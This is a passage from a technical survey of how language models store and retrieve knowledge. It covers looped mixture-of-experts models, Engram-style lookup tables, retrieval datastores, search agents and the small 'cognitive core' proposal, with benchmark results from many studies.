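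A test at Meta used far more training. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) used the same amount of computation to train each of two mixture-of-experts models, a looped one with 1.3 billion parameters and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion.

| Test | Looped model, 1 loop | Looped model, 4 loops | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 18.6% | 31.5% | 29.8% |
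| GSM8K (word problems) | 10.5% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| TriviaQA (closed-book) | 18.2% | 27.1% | 39.8% |
| Natural Questions (closed-book) | 5.7% | 9.8% | 13.8% |

With four loops, the smaller model matched the larger one on reasoning despite shorter training, but was far behind on facts. Storage may not be the only reason for the factual gap. Looping used up so much of the budget that the smaller model trained on about 3 trillion tokens, while the larger model, which did not loop, trained on about 6 trillion. The smaller model's training data therefore repeated each fact less often.

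Chen and colleagues also found that each further loop adds less than the one before. In their best-fitting scaling law, the gain from looping approaches a ceiling, so no number of loops would make up for a large enough difference in size. The ceiling is higher for mixture-of-experts models, which can send a token to different experts on each loop and so use parameters that earlier loops did not.

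Gao and colleagues report the opposite result, that looping is worthwhile overall. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. They compared it with an ordinary model of 30 billion parameters, training both on 800 billion tokens. Loopie was behind at first, overtook the larger model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead. Smaller versions at four sizes also beat their ordinary counterparts.

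Two features of this comparison help explain the disagreement. Gao and colleagues matched the models by training time, not by the number of operations. Storing fewer layers freed memory and made the hardware more efficient, so Loopie did roughly 40% more computation per token in the same time. Matching by time is reasonable for a developer who pays for hardware by the hour. The score was an average over eight multiple-choice tests, mostly of common sense, science and reading. None of them requires a model to produce an obscure fact from memory, as TriviaQA does, so Loopie's lead does not show that looping makes up for storing less.

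None of these experiments found that looping increases how many facts a model can store. Looping helped models combine stored facts and, in several cases, produce individual facts they could not produce with fewer loops. The direct measurement of capacity covers only models of up to 40 million parameters. Studies of larger models infer storage from test scores, which also depend on training.

If loops do not add storage, designers can try adding it separately. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) combined looping with memory banks, which are extra parameters that hold information. Looping alone improved performance on mathematics but did little for common-sense questions, which depend on knowledge. Adding the memory banks narrowed that gap. The results are preliminary, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for models with many billions of parameters.

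## A lookup table built into the model

A looped model does more computation with the same stored parameters. Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, instead adds a large table of stored vectors that needs almost no computation to use, so the model's layers have less to work out. Cheng, Tian and colleagues introduced it in January 2026 in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. In their main experiment, reasoning improved more than factual recall did. By the autumn, both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had built such tables into released models.

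### From a phrase to a row of the table

Much of ordinary text consists of names and set phrases whose meaning hardly changes. A model computes that meaning afresh each time, although a table could supply it in one step. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier study that translated a model's internal state into words, layer by layer, as it processed "Diana, Princess of Wales". The state at the last word stood for Wales, the country, in the first layers, then for the title, and for Diana only at the sixth layer.

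Engram uses only the last few tokens to choose which rows to look up. It first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, which shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. At each position, it then takes the last two tokens as one phrase and the last three as another. The roughly 99,000 merged tokens can form nearly 10 billion pairs and about 10^15 triples, too many for each to have its own row, so a fixed formula called a *hash function* turns each phrase into a row number in a much smaller table. Unrelated phrases sometimes get the same row, so Engram uses eight tables for each phrase length, each with its own formula. Two phrases that share a row in one table will probably have separate rows in the others. Engram joins all the rows it finds into one vector, e. Training fills the rows the same way it adjusts the other parameters.

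Because e depends only on the phrase, it may not suit the context. A *gate* therefore controls how much of it enters the model. Write h for the model's internal state at that position, which already reflects earlier text. Engram multiplies e by one learned matrix to get a key and by another to get a value, and calculates

gate = σ(h · key / √d).

Here h and the key have already been scaled to a standard size, d is the number of entries in each, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Engram multiplies the value by the gate and adds the result to the internal state. In the trained model, the gate was largest at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

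In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert is a small network that transforms the internal state, and the model chooses experts according to that state. Reading a table row takes no such computation, and the row's address depends only on the text, so the software can work out in advance which rows it will need and fetch them from the computer's ordinary memory while the first layer runs. When Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion, the model processed text only 2.8% more slowly.

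### Dividing the spare parameters

Cheng and colleagues tested how best to divide the parameters that stay inactive on a given token between experts and table rows. They trained models of two sizes, one with 5.7 billion parameters, of which 568 million are active per token, and the other with 9.9 billion, of which 993 million are active. Within each size, they replaced experts with table rows while keeping the total and active parameter counts fixed, so every model of that size did the same amount of computation per token.

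The loss on text held back from training was lowest when experts had 75–80% of the inactive parameters, and it rose on either side of that range. At the larger size, it fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 near the best split, a 1.4% reduction in perplexity. Models with only 40% of these parameters in experts still predicted text about as well as those with experts alone.

Cheng and colleagues explain why both extremes do worse. A model with only experts has to rebuild fixed phrases by computation. If it has too few experts, it has less specialised processing for anything that depends on context, and a table addressed by two or three tokens can't replace that processing. The explanation is plausible, but the curve would have the same shape if adding experts and adding table rows each had diminishing returns.

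*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese company Meituan, supports combining tables with experts but finds different limits. Its models add the table's output at the input. Tables were worthwhile only once a model had plenty of experts; before that, adding more experts helped more. Tables lost their advantage when they took up more than about half of all parameters, though wider models could use larger tables.

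The split that gives the lowest loss may also not be the best for answering questions. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report by the Qwen team, larger tables kept lowering the loss while test accuracy levelled off, and the two measures favoured different splits when the number of parameters was fixed. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion parameters in its table and 125 billion elsewhere, so the table holds 29% of the total. DeepSeek's released model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has 196 billion in tables and 552 billion elsewhere, or 26% in tables.

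### More reasoning with the same number of parameters

In a larger test, Cheng and colleagues trained three models on the same 262 billion tokens, each using 3.8 billion parameters per token. The first was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters and 72 experts to choose from. The second was the same size, but a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the experts. The third kept the remaining 55 experts but had a table of 18.5 billion parameters, for a total of 39.5 billion.

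| Test | Experts only, 27B | With table, 27B | Larger table, 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (closed-book, often obscure subjects) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| TriviaQA (closed-book) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |
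| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |

The gain on MMLU was 3.0 points. The paper's summary gives it as 3.4, which is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test. Some gains rest on few questions, since three points on HumanEval are five problems out of 164. But the 27-billion-parameter model with a table did better on all 27 tests in the comparison, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

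A bigger store of facts does not explain the gains well either, because the closed-book scores rose least. This fits the earlier estimates of knowledge capacity. If a parameter holds about 2 bits of facts wherever it sits in the model, moving parameters from experts to a table makes no extra room. The largest model does have extra room, because its table has 12.8 billion more parameters, and it recalled somewhat more. It did not improve on MATH or HumanEval, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to too little training.

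Storing knowledge and deriving answers compete for parameters in this design, but they also help each other. The model with a table reasoned better than the one without and recalled at least as many facts.

### Switching the table off

To see what the table contributes, Cheng and colleagues blocked its output in the trained 27-billion-parameter model. Scores on factual tests dropped to 29–44% of their former level, with TriviaQA falling furthest. On reading comprehension tests, where the passage contains the answer, the model kept 81–93% of its score. The researchers conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts.

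That conclusion may be too strong. The model never trained without its table, so removing the table also disrupts the later layers. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues draw conclusions only from the factual and reading tests, where the contrast was clearest. The test also can't distinguish a table that holds a fact from one that holds something needed to recall it. If a row identifies a novel and a later layer supplies its author, blocking the row loses the answer even though the row doesn't contain it. The model with experts alone did nearly as well on TriviaQA, so training with a table seems mainly to have changed where facts are stored or how the model retrieves them.

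In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the two released models by setting every row of the table to zero. On PopQA, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 52% to 16% and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from 40% to 27%. The DeepSeek model's answers were still well formed, but most were factually wrong. TriviaQA scores fell less, from 83% to 68% for DeepSeek and from 75% to 66% for Qwen. These much larger models apparently store many well-known facts outside the table and depend on it mainly for obscure ones.

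In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gates were also generally smaller for common phrases than for rare ones across 4,000 questions. For example, in a question about the author of *The Pianoplayers*, a little-known novel by Anthony Burgess, one gate was 0.035 on "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three pieces of "Pianoplayers".

Chen, Li and colleagues also compressed the tables, which gives another check on how much a parameter can hold. Storing each number of the DeepSeek table in about 2.1 bits instead of 8.25 lowered its PopQA score by only 0.9 points. A number stored in 2.1 bits can hold at most 2.1 bits of facts, so nearly all the stored facts used on the test fit within roughly the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. At about 1 bit, the score fell by 3.9 points overall and by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects.

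### Whether the table frees layers for reasoning

Cheng and colleagues think that reasoning improves because the early layers no longer have to rebuild familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. As evidence, they applied the output step to the internal state after each layer and found that the predictions of models with a table approached their final form sooner, especially in the early layers. At the end of the names of people and places, the internal state at layer 5 of the model with a table most resembled the state at about layer 12 of the model without one. In a smaller, 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2 and became less useful the later they placed it.

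Cheng and colleagues suggest that a table also frees *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, from work on neighbouring words. They compared two models, one with a table and one without, that had reached the same loss before being trained on long texts. On a test of retrieving several items hidden in a 32,000-token text, the model with a table scored 97% and the other scored 84%.

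These results show that phrases are ready in earlier layers, but not that the model uses the later layers it frees up to reason. The comparison of layers also used names, where a table should help most. Liu and colleagues found that a table helped less in deeper models, which offers some support because those models already have more layers to spare. But their table enters only at the input, so its contribution may fade over many layers.

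Another experiment suggests that help with phrases can improve reasoning without adding any facts. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's existing vectors for the last few tokens and added the result to its internal state wherever the two pointed in similar directions. This required no table and no training. Across six small models, scores rose by 1.6 to 4.3 points on HumanEval and by 1.7 to 6.6 on GPQA-Diamond, but by at most 0.3 on PopQA. The size of the GPQA-Diamond gain is uncertain because the test has only 198 questions and some of the models started near chance.

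Other teams that trained Engram themselves found smaller benefits. In *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026), models with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 52.4% on nine tests with a table and 52.0% without. At 0.92 billion, the table lowered the average from 45.6% to 45.0%, although a single test of yes-or-no questions accounts for the whole loss. Filling much of the table with internal states from a larger, already trained model raised the 2.8-billion-parameter average to 53.9%, so a small model can benefit from phrases that another model has already processed.

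In *FactorEngram*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added tables to ordinary dense models without removing anything. In a model with a billion parameters outside the table, average accuracy rose only from 55.6% to 55.8%. On the hardest of three retrieval tests with long texts, accuracy fell from 26% to 17%, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues had found. It reached 44% with a redesigned table that had separate gates for different components of each stored vector. The long-text benefit therefore seems to depend on details of the design or on scale.

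The benefit also depends on the kind of task. *Lngram* (2026), which looks up table entries by patterns in the model's internal state instead of by tokens, reports gains mainly on tests of knowledge and common sense. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested lookup memory with two Qwen models on biology and chemistry problems, and found that it corrected some answers and made others wrong. Memory raised Qwen3-8B's score on ordering laboratory steps from 39% to 43%. But adding it to a fine-tuned version of the same model lowered the score on questions about laboratory procedures from 60% to 39%.

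The main evidence that tables help reasoning is DeepSeek's own comparison at 27 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also trained a larger model, with over 30 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in tables, and it outperformed a model of the same size that had experts but no tables. Other teams tested Engram itself only in much smaller models, and the tests that switched off the tables in released models covered only knowledge. If Cheng and colleagues are right about why tables help, shrinking a model by removing what it has memorised could also weaken its reasoning, because its layers would again have to work out the meaning of every familiar phrase.

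## Keeping facts in a searchable collection outside the model

Engram's table is part of the model, so changing a fact in it takes more training. Retrieval augmentation keeps facts as ordinary text outside the model. The model must still understand the passages it receives and reason from them.

### From a collection of text to an answer

Preparing the datastore is a one-time job. Software splits the documents into short passages, often a few hundred words each. An *embedding model*, usually a small network, turns each passage into a vector, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software then stores the vectors in an index it can search quickly.

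When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the index returns the passages whose vectors are closest. Many systems then run a *reranker*, a slower model that reads the question together with each passage and sorts the passages by relevance. The software puts the top few into the prompt with the question, and the language model writes its answer. The model's parameters stay the same, but the passages can supply facts it never stored, so its accuracy can exceed the limit for closed-book answers.

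Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested this approach at a large scale. They built a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, encyclopedias, code and forums, split it into 256-word passages, and gave each model the three that best matched each query. The table shows the results for Llama-2 7B.

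| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | Full datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 26.6% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.8% | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6% | 38.5% | 39.4% |

On the first two tests, the 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer than 100 billion tokens in its datastore to beat both the 13-billion version and the newer Llama-3 8B, neither of which used retrieval. On MMLU and MedQA, which require more reasoning, retrieval never let a smaller model beat a larger one.

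Weak models could use retrieved facts to answer trivia questions but not to reason. With retrieval and the same amount of training computation, Pythia models did about as well on trivia as OLMo models, which had trained on more and better text. On MMLU and MedQA, Pythia stayed near chance even with 12 billion parameters and the full datastore, while OLMo improved. Shao and colleagues infer that models learn to copy answers from a passage early in training, but that reasoning from a passage takes a more capable model. They add that the datastore may have lacked the right textbooks and medical literature.

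Indexing text takes far less computation than training on it. The embedding model had 177 million parameters and read each token once. By the earlier formulas for training and generation, embedding a token took less than a hundredth of the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on it. This comparison leaves out the extra computation for the longer prompts.

### Dividing text between training and the datastore

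A developer with a fixed amount of text could train a model on all of it or hold some back for the datastore. Singh, Yu and colleagues (*To Memorize or to Retrieve*, 2026) studied this choice by training models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The datastores held up to 20 billion tokens from the same source, and in the main experiments the models had not been trained on that text. The researchers tested the models on nine sets of questions covering facts, science and common sense, and gave them five passages from the datastore for each question.

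To fit a scaling law, Singh and colleagues used a loss that measures how improbable a model finds the correct answer. With P parameters, T training tokens and R datastore tokens, and with the constants that set the units absorbed into C and η, the law is

loss = E + A/P^α + B/T^β − C × P^(−δ) × (T/P)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR).

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law. The last is the gain from retrieval, which would be the same for every model if δ and ζ were zero. Both were positive on seven of the nine sets, so smaller models and models with less training per parameter gained more. For Natural Questions, δ was 0.60 and ζ was 0.26. A model a tenth of the size would gain about four times as much at the same number of training tokens per parameter, and a model of the same size with a tenth of the training would gain 1.8 times as much. When the researchers left out all the retrieval results for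 some models and predicted them from the rest, the average error was 6.3%.

The pattern reversed for accuracy. On most of the six multiple-choice tests, the larger and longer-trained models gained most. A passage on the right subject may raise the probability a small model assigns to the wrong options as well as the correct one. For a developer who cares about right answers, this result matters more than the fitted law.

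Singh and colleagues compared training on a token with adding it to the datastore by calculating how much extra training would have lowered the loss as much as the datastore did. A token lowered the loss more in training until the model had trained on about 5 tokens per parameter, and more in the datastore after that. On Natural Questions, one datastore token replaced 0.23 training tokens when the model had trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten tokens per parameter and 13.6 at a hundred.

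Developers now train far beyond 5 tokens per parameter, so by this measure they should add the next token to the datastore. But the ratio can be high simply because further training barely helps. The gain per datastore token shrank as models grew and had largely levelled off by 3 billion parameters.

A developer can also use the same text for training and retrieval. For models of 728 million parameters and up, a datastore of text the model had already trained on gave 72–92% of the gain from unseen text. The advantage of unseen text was largest in models with little training and generally fell towards zero as training increased. Singh and colleagues conclude that retrieval works mainly by giving a model access to text it has already trained on.

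That figure is probably weaker evidence about forgotten facts than it seems. The researchers read the retrieved passages and found that many were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. The share of exactly right answers on Natural Questions and SimpleQA hardly changed. If a passage helps mostly by establishing the topic, seen and unseen text should work about equally well, whatever the model remembers.

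This may also explain why a small datastore seemed to be enough. A datastore with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain, whereas Shao and colleagues saw no sign of gains levelling off up to 1.4 trillion tokens. A billion tokens of random web text will contain something about most topics, but seldom a specific fact such as the year a particular museum opened.

### What training left behind

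Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence on this point, using larger models and better retrieval. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, they trained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, then let the models search their own training data. MMLU accuracy rose from 49% to 61% for the smallest model and from 76% to 82% for the largest.

They also fitted a curve relating MMLU accuracy to training computation and used it to estimate how much more training would have had the same effect as retrieval. From the smallest model to the largest, the estimates were 5.3, 7.2, 4.7, 4.2 and 2.9 times as much computation. Limiting the search to roughly the amount of text each model had trained on made little difference on MMLU or Math-500, so the gain did not depend on extra text.

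They then combined retrieval with majority voting, using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | SimpleQA | MMLU | Math-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 1.5% | 71.6% | 48.7% | 30.6% |
| With voting | no benefit | 75.3% | 55.9% | 31.4% |
| With retrieval and reranking | 74.0% | 77.7% | 56.8% | 34.8% |
| With both | no further benefit | 81.0% | 64.3% | 36.1% |

With its parameters unchanged, the model answered 1.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory and 74% when given passages to read. On MMLU and Math-500, the gain from combining extra computation with passages was about the sum of their separate gains, so the two seem to help in different ways on those benchmarks. Varying the passages between attempts raised the MMLU score slightly further, to 82.1%.

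Some of these gains could come from retrieving documents that contain the test questions. Fang and colleagues found 14% of MMLU and 32% of Math-500 in the datasets. Removing documents that overlapped with the questions barely changed the MMLU result. It reduced the gain on Math-500, but a clear improvement remained.

The results show that much of the usable knowledge in a text remains unavailable to a model after ordinary training. This is unsurprising, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 appearances of each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, while the largest model here was trained on Wikipedia for fewer than four passes. Retrieval can't show whether a model failed to store a fact or failed to recall it, since providing a passage helps in both cases. The falling multiplier suggests that less of the knowledge is unavailable to larger models.

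Retrieval may do more than supply missing facts. Averaged over the five models, it helped as much as multiplying training computation by 6.2 on science and mathematics questions, but only by 2.5 on the humanities. Fang and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt may also let the model do more processing.

### A tool in place of a table of sums

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) gives a theorem on how much a tool can reduce what a model has to memorise. A verifier must judge whether a + b = c, where a and b run from 0 to M − 1 and c from 0 to 2M − 2, which gives roughly 2M³ possible equations. According to a lemma based on earlier work by Brown and others, any training method with nearly the lowest possible error must leave on the order of M³ bits of information about its independently drawn training examples in the trained parameters.

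By the theorem, the requirement falls to zero when the model has a tool. If the tool always checks the equation correctly and the model always returns the tool's result, the model makes no errors, whatever examples it saw. Its parameters need not depend on X, so the mutual information between X and θ can be zero.

These assumptions are strong, since they require that the tool never fails, that the model never misuses it, and that the knowledge needed to call it is not counted. The bound without a tool, M³, is also too high for addition. For M = 1,000, the bound is a billion bits, but a table of all the sums has M² entries of about 11 bits each, or 11 million bits in total. A model that has learned to carry digits needs even fewer. The lemma fits a verifier that treats each equation as an unrelated fact. Kang and colleagues describe the setting as idealised and the result as a conceptual illustration.

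The contrast is more convincing for facts that follow no rule. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can hold in its parameters, while a model that queries an outside store can recall an unlimited number. They also found that teaching a pretrained model to use a tool worked better than training new facts into it.

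In Kang and colleagues' main experiments, the tool was a code interpreter, which calculates results instead of looking them up. A one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, along with a short program to check the arithmetic in each solution. The software discarded solutions that failed the check, and a second verifier scored the rest. With this method, the small model outperformed Llama 3.1 8B when the larger model answered each problem only once. The method helped most on medium-difficulty problems that involve calculation, but it lowered accuracy in geometry and on the hardest problems.

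### Agents that search repeatedly

The systems described so far search once, usually with the question as the query. That fails when the question does not name what the system needs to find. To learn where a film's director went to school, for example, a system has to identify the director first and then search again.

A *search agent* is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results, reasons about them and decides whether to continue. *ModalSearcher* (2026) traces the change from single lookups to such agents. One early system, Search-o1, issues a query whenever the model is uncertain about something. Search-R1 teaches a model when to search and what to search for, using reinforcement learning that rewards the final result. *AdaSearch* (2025) adds a preliminary step in which the model judges whether it can answer from its stored knowledge.

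A larger reasoning budget can also give an agent more information, because each round adds both thinking and text to read. The agent's score may therefore keep rising with its budget even on questions where thinking longer without outside text doesn't help, so the rise alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from thinking.

Testing models without search helps separate the effect of longer thinking from that of stored knowledge. *DeepStress* (2026) reports such results for GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions usually take many searches to answer. The model got 2% right at low, medium and high effort. On HotpotQA, which asks easier multi-step questions about Wikipedia, its accuracy rose from 61% to 69% as effort increased.

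*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests models with and without search on facts too recent for them to have stored. Annotators wrote 335 questions that each depend on an obscure event from the previous 90 days. All eleven models scored below 2% without tools and between 28% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43% (GPT-5.4) with search.

### Knowing what to search for

An agent that can search still needs stored knowledge, because it has to come up with something to look for. The same eleven agents scored 51–77% on the older BrowseComp questions, 14 to 36 points more than on the recent ones. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the older questions and 31% of the recent ones, so the agents' advantage on the older set probably came from stored knowledge. Some of the answers were themselves stored, since the six models tested without tools got 20–45% of the BrowseComp questions right at least once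 in four attempts.

Stored knowledge also guided the searches. *LiveBrowseComp* traces where the key information in each query first appeared. In every model examined, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from something it had read, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. This is often sensible, since checking a good guess is quicker than exploring, and the agents finished many of the older questions in very few steps.

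Searching for a guessed answer works badly when the guess is wrong. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) gives the example of a search for a ramen shop near Tokyo station that has a red lantern outside. An agent might first try Ichiran, a well-known chain. When the results do not match the clues, GPT-5.5 tends to drop the guess and return to the question, while Claude Opus 4.7 tends to keep searching for Ichiran. This was a key difference in behaviour between the two models, which also differed considerably in accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus.

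A failed search can leave a model worse off than no search. Another *LiveBrowseComp* experiment removed every document that supported the right answer and kept irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models that had correctly answered 26% of the questions from memory, counting the best of four attempts, now correctly answered 6%. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The score does not distinguish a model that was misled from one that declined to give an answer it could not confirm, and declining would sometimes be the better response.

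### Missing documents, wrong sources and the cost of looking

Some failures occur because the datastore lacks the needed facts. Fang and colleagues compared two versions of Wikipedia from June 2025. Llama 3.1 8B answered 59% of SimpleQA questions with a widely used text version and 69% with one that preserved more of the tables and information boxes. Adding the other web pages that the question writers had cited raised the score to 85%, but the large public web crawl that many datasets draw on contained only a small fraction of those pages.

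Other failures occur between finding a passage and using it. In *Programmatic Search Agents*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that a search system may retrieve the supporting passage without showing it to the agent. Even when agents did receive supporting evidence in the *LiveBrowseComp* tests, it appeared in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

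Irrelevant text can be fairly harmless in a single lookup. In Fang and colleagues' tests, adding large amounts of general web text to a Wikipedia datastore barely affected SimpleQA accuracy. Singh and colleagues found little worth retrieving for mathematics. Their searches for grade-school word problems returned worksheets, product listings and dictionary pages, which helped only with an occasional unit conversion.

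Search also takes computation and storage. In Singh and colleagues' set-up, retrieval for a million queries to a model with a billion parameters added about 2% to the computation used to train it, so retrieval for fifty million queries would have used as much as training did. An index of 20 billion tokens took up about 4 gigabytes, and the text took up to 80 more. Indexing used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters and took twelve times as much computation as training the smallest language model. An agent can use much more computation per question. *LiveBrowseComp* allowed up to 250 steps and 256,000 tokens.

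False sources are harder to guard against, because a model that relies on its passages will repeat their errors. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes a test for this that plants wrong answers in the search results for 418 questions. Some are plausible, such as an answer that used to be correct. Some belong to a different question, and others are invented, such as the year 54543 in place of 1971. A model needs very little stored knowledge to reject the year 54543, but to reject an outdated answer it must already have the current one stored or find a second source.

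## The proposal for a small reasoning model with little knowledge

A model that can look facts up may not need to store many of them. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, proposed such a model, which he calls a *cognitive core*, in a post of 27 June 2025. Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* summarises the post. The core would have a few billion parameters, give up encyclopedic knowledge for capability, and run all the time on every personal computer. That October, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he guessed that in twenty years people could have a productive conversation with a model of only a billion parameters. The model would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

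### Two reasons for storing less

One reason to build such a model is that it would need less memory and computation. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Sean Goedecke estimates that a phone would need about 30 seconds per token to run a leading large model, because the parameters don't fit in its memory, so it would have to keep moving them in and out. A model with three billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up only 1.5 gigabytes. Goedecke adds that it seems wasteful to compute with parameters that store the order of the kings of England when a user asks which email is most important. Mixture-of-experts models and tables like Engram reduce that computation, but the device still has to store the parameters.

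Karpathy's other reason is that memory interferes with thinking. He describes pretraining as doing two unrelated things, filling a model with facts and building general procedures, such as picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. He thinks models rely too much on the facts and so perform poorly on anything unlike what is on the internet. People can't recite a random sequence after one reading, which forces them to look for patterns, whereas a model can sometimes recite one after training on it once or twice. For example, when he wrote nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot, he used his own routine instead of a standard component for synchronising eight graphics processors, and the coding assistants he tried kept pushing him to use the standard one.

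The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, accepts the argument from cost but doubts that knowledge tends to get in the way. He has seen the same stubborn mistakes, and thinks it is reasonable for models to treat code as standard by default. The problem, in his view, is that they continue to do so after the user corrects them. If so, the models need to make better use of the prompt, and deleting their knowledge of the standard component would be a crude fix. A reader of the post took Karpathy to mean that memorising gets in the way of learning. That claim is about training, so removing facts from a finished model would not fully test it.

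The cost argument works if a model that stores fewer facts reasons nearly as well as one that stores more, but the argument about memory requires the model with fewer facts to reason better.

Karpathy expects that developers will need large models to produce the small one, because training it on ordinary text will not be enough. In a 2024 post quoted by Simon Willison, he wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, and that it takes large models to rewrite the data into a cleaner form for smaller ones. He also wants the small model to keep some basic knowledge, since a model that looked up everything could not think in its head. *The Lottery LLM Hypothesis, Rethinking What Abilities Should LLM Compression Preserve?* (2025) formally states a related conjecture that, for a given model and problem, some smaller model can do about as well if it has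 a multi-step reasoning procedure and outside documents.

### Whether facts need more parameters than code

If facts take up most of a model's parameters, the best model size should depend on what the developer wants the model to do. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. With a fixed training budget, a larger model must train on less text. With their smallest budget, 6 × 10^18 operations, a model with 100 million parameters can train on 10 billion tokens, and one with 200 million can train on 5 billion.

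The researchers trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest. For each budget and each test, they plotted the loss on the correct answer against model size, fitted a parabola, and took its lowest point as the best size. They looked for a pattern in some of their 19 sets of factual questions and programming tasks, then checked it on the others. Compared with the model size that Meta's Llama 3 team had found best for predicting text in general, the best models for factual questions had more parameters and were trained on less text, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more.

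The training mix might have caused this, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues therefore varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to over 80% at the smallest compute budget. Raising either share raised the best model size for that skill, presumably because there was more to learn. But at equal shares, the best size was still larger for factual questions than for code, and it rose faster. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. The Train-to-Test experiments on arithmetic and capital cities gave similar results.

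This supports the idea that storage accounts for much of a model's size, but it does not show that a core is possible. Code is only a stand-in for reasoning here, and a model with a low loss on a reference solution may still fail to write a working program. The control for the training mix also covers only the smallest budget. More importantly, the models that did best on code had trained on the same factual text as the others, so a skill that favours a smaller model may still depend on facts that model has learned.

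### Removing memorised components

Another approach is to take a trained model, remove the parts that hold memorised text, and see which abilities it loses. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They separated these parts from the rest by *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in a particular direction.

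A mechanism that the model uses for many texts, such as one for grammar, has moderate curvature on all of them, so its average curvature is high. The loss on a memorised passage is very sensitive to changes in the weights along a few directions, but these directions differ between passages, so their average curvature over a large sample of text is close to zero.

The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model. For each parameter matrix W that they studied, they recorded the signals going in and the error signals coming back. These gave them a set of input directions v_j, each with a strength μ_j, and a set of output directions u_i, each with a strength λ_i. Every pair of directions defines one component of the matrix, with

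size = u_iᵀ W v_j and curvature ≈ λ_i × μ_j.

They kept enough of the highest-curvature components to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They edited only three of the model's 32 layers. The calculation doesn't need a list of memorised passages, although they used one to choose the layers.

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
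| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still reason logically and answer questions using a source text, as a supporter of the cognitive core would hope. It also lost rare facts far more than common ones. Its accuracy in naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% in relative terms, while its accuracy in naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

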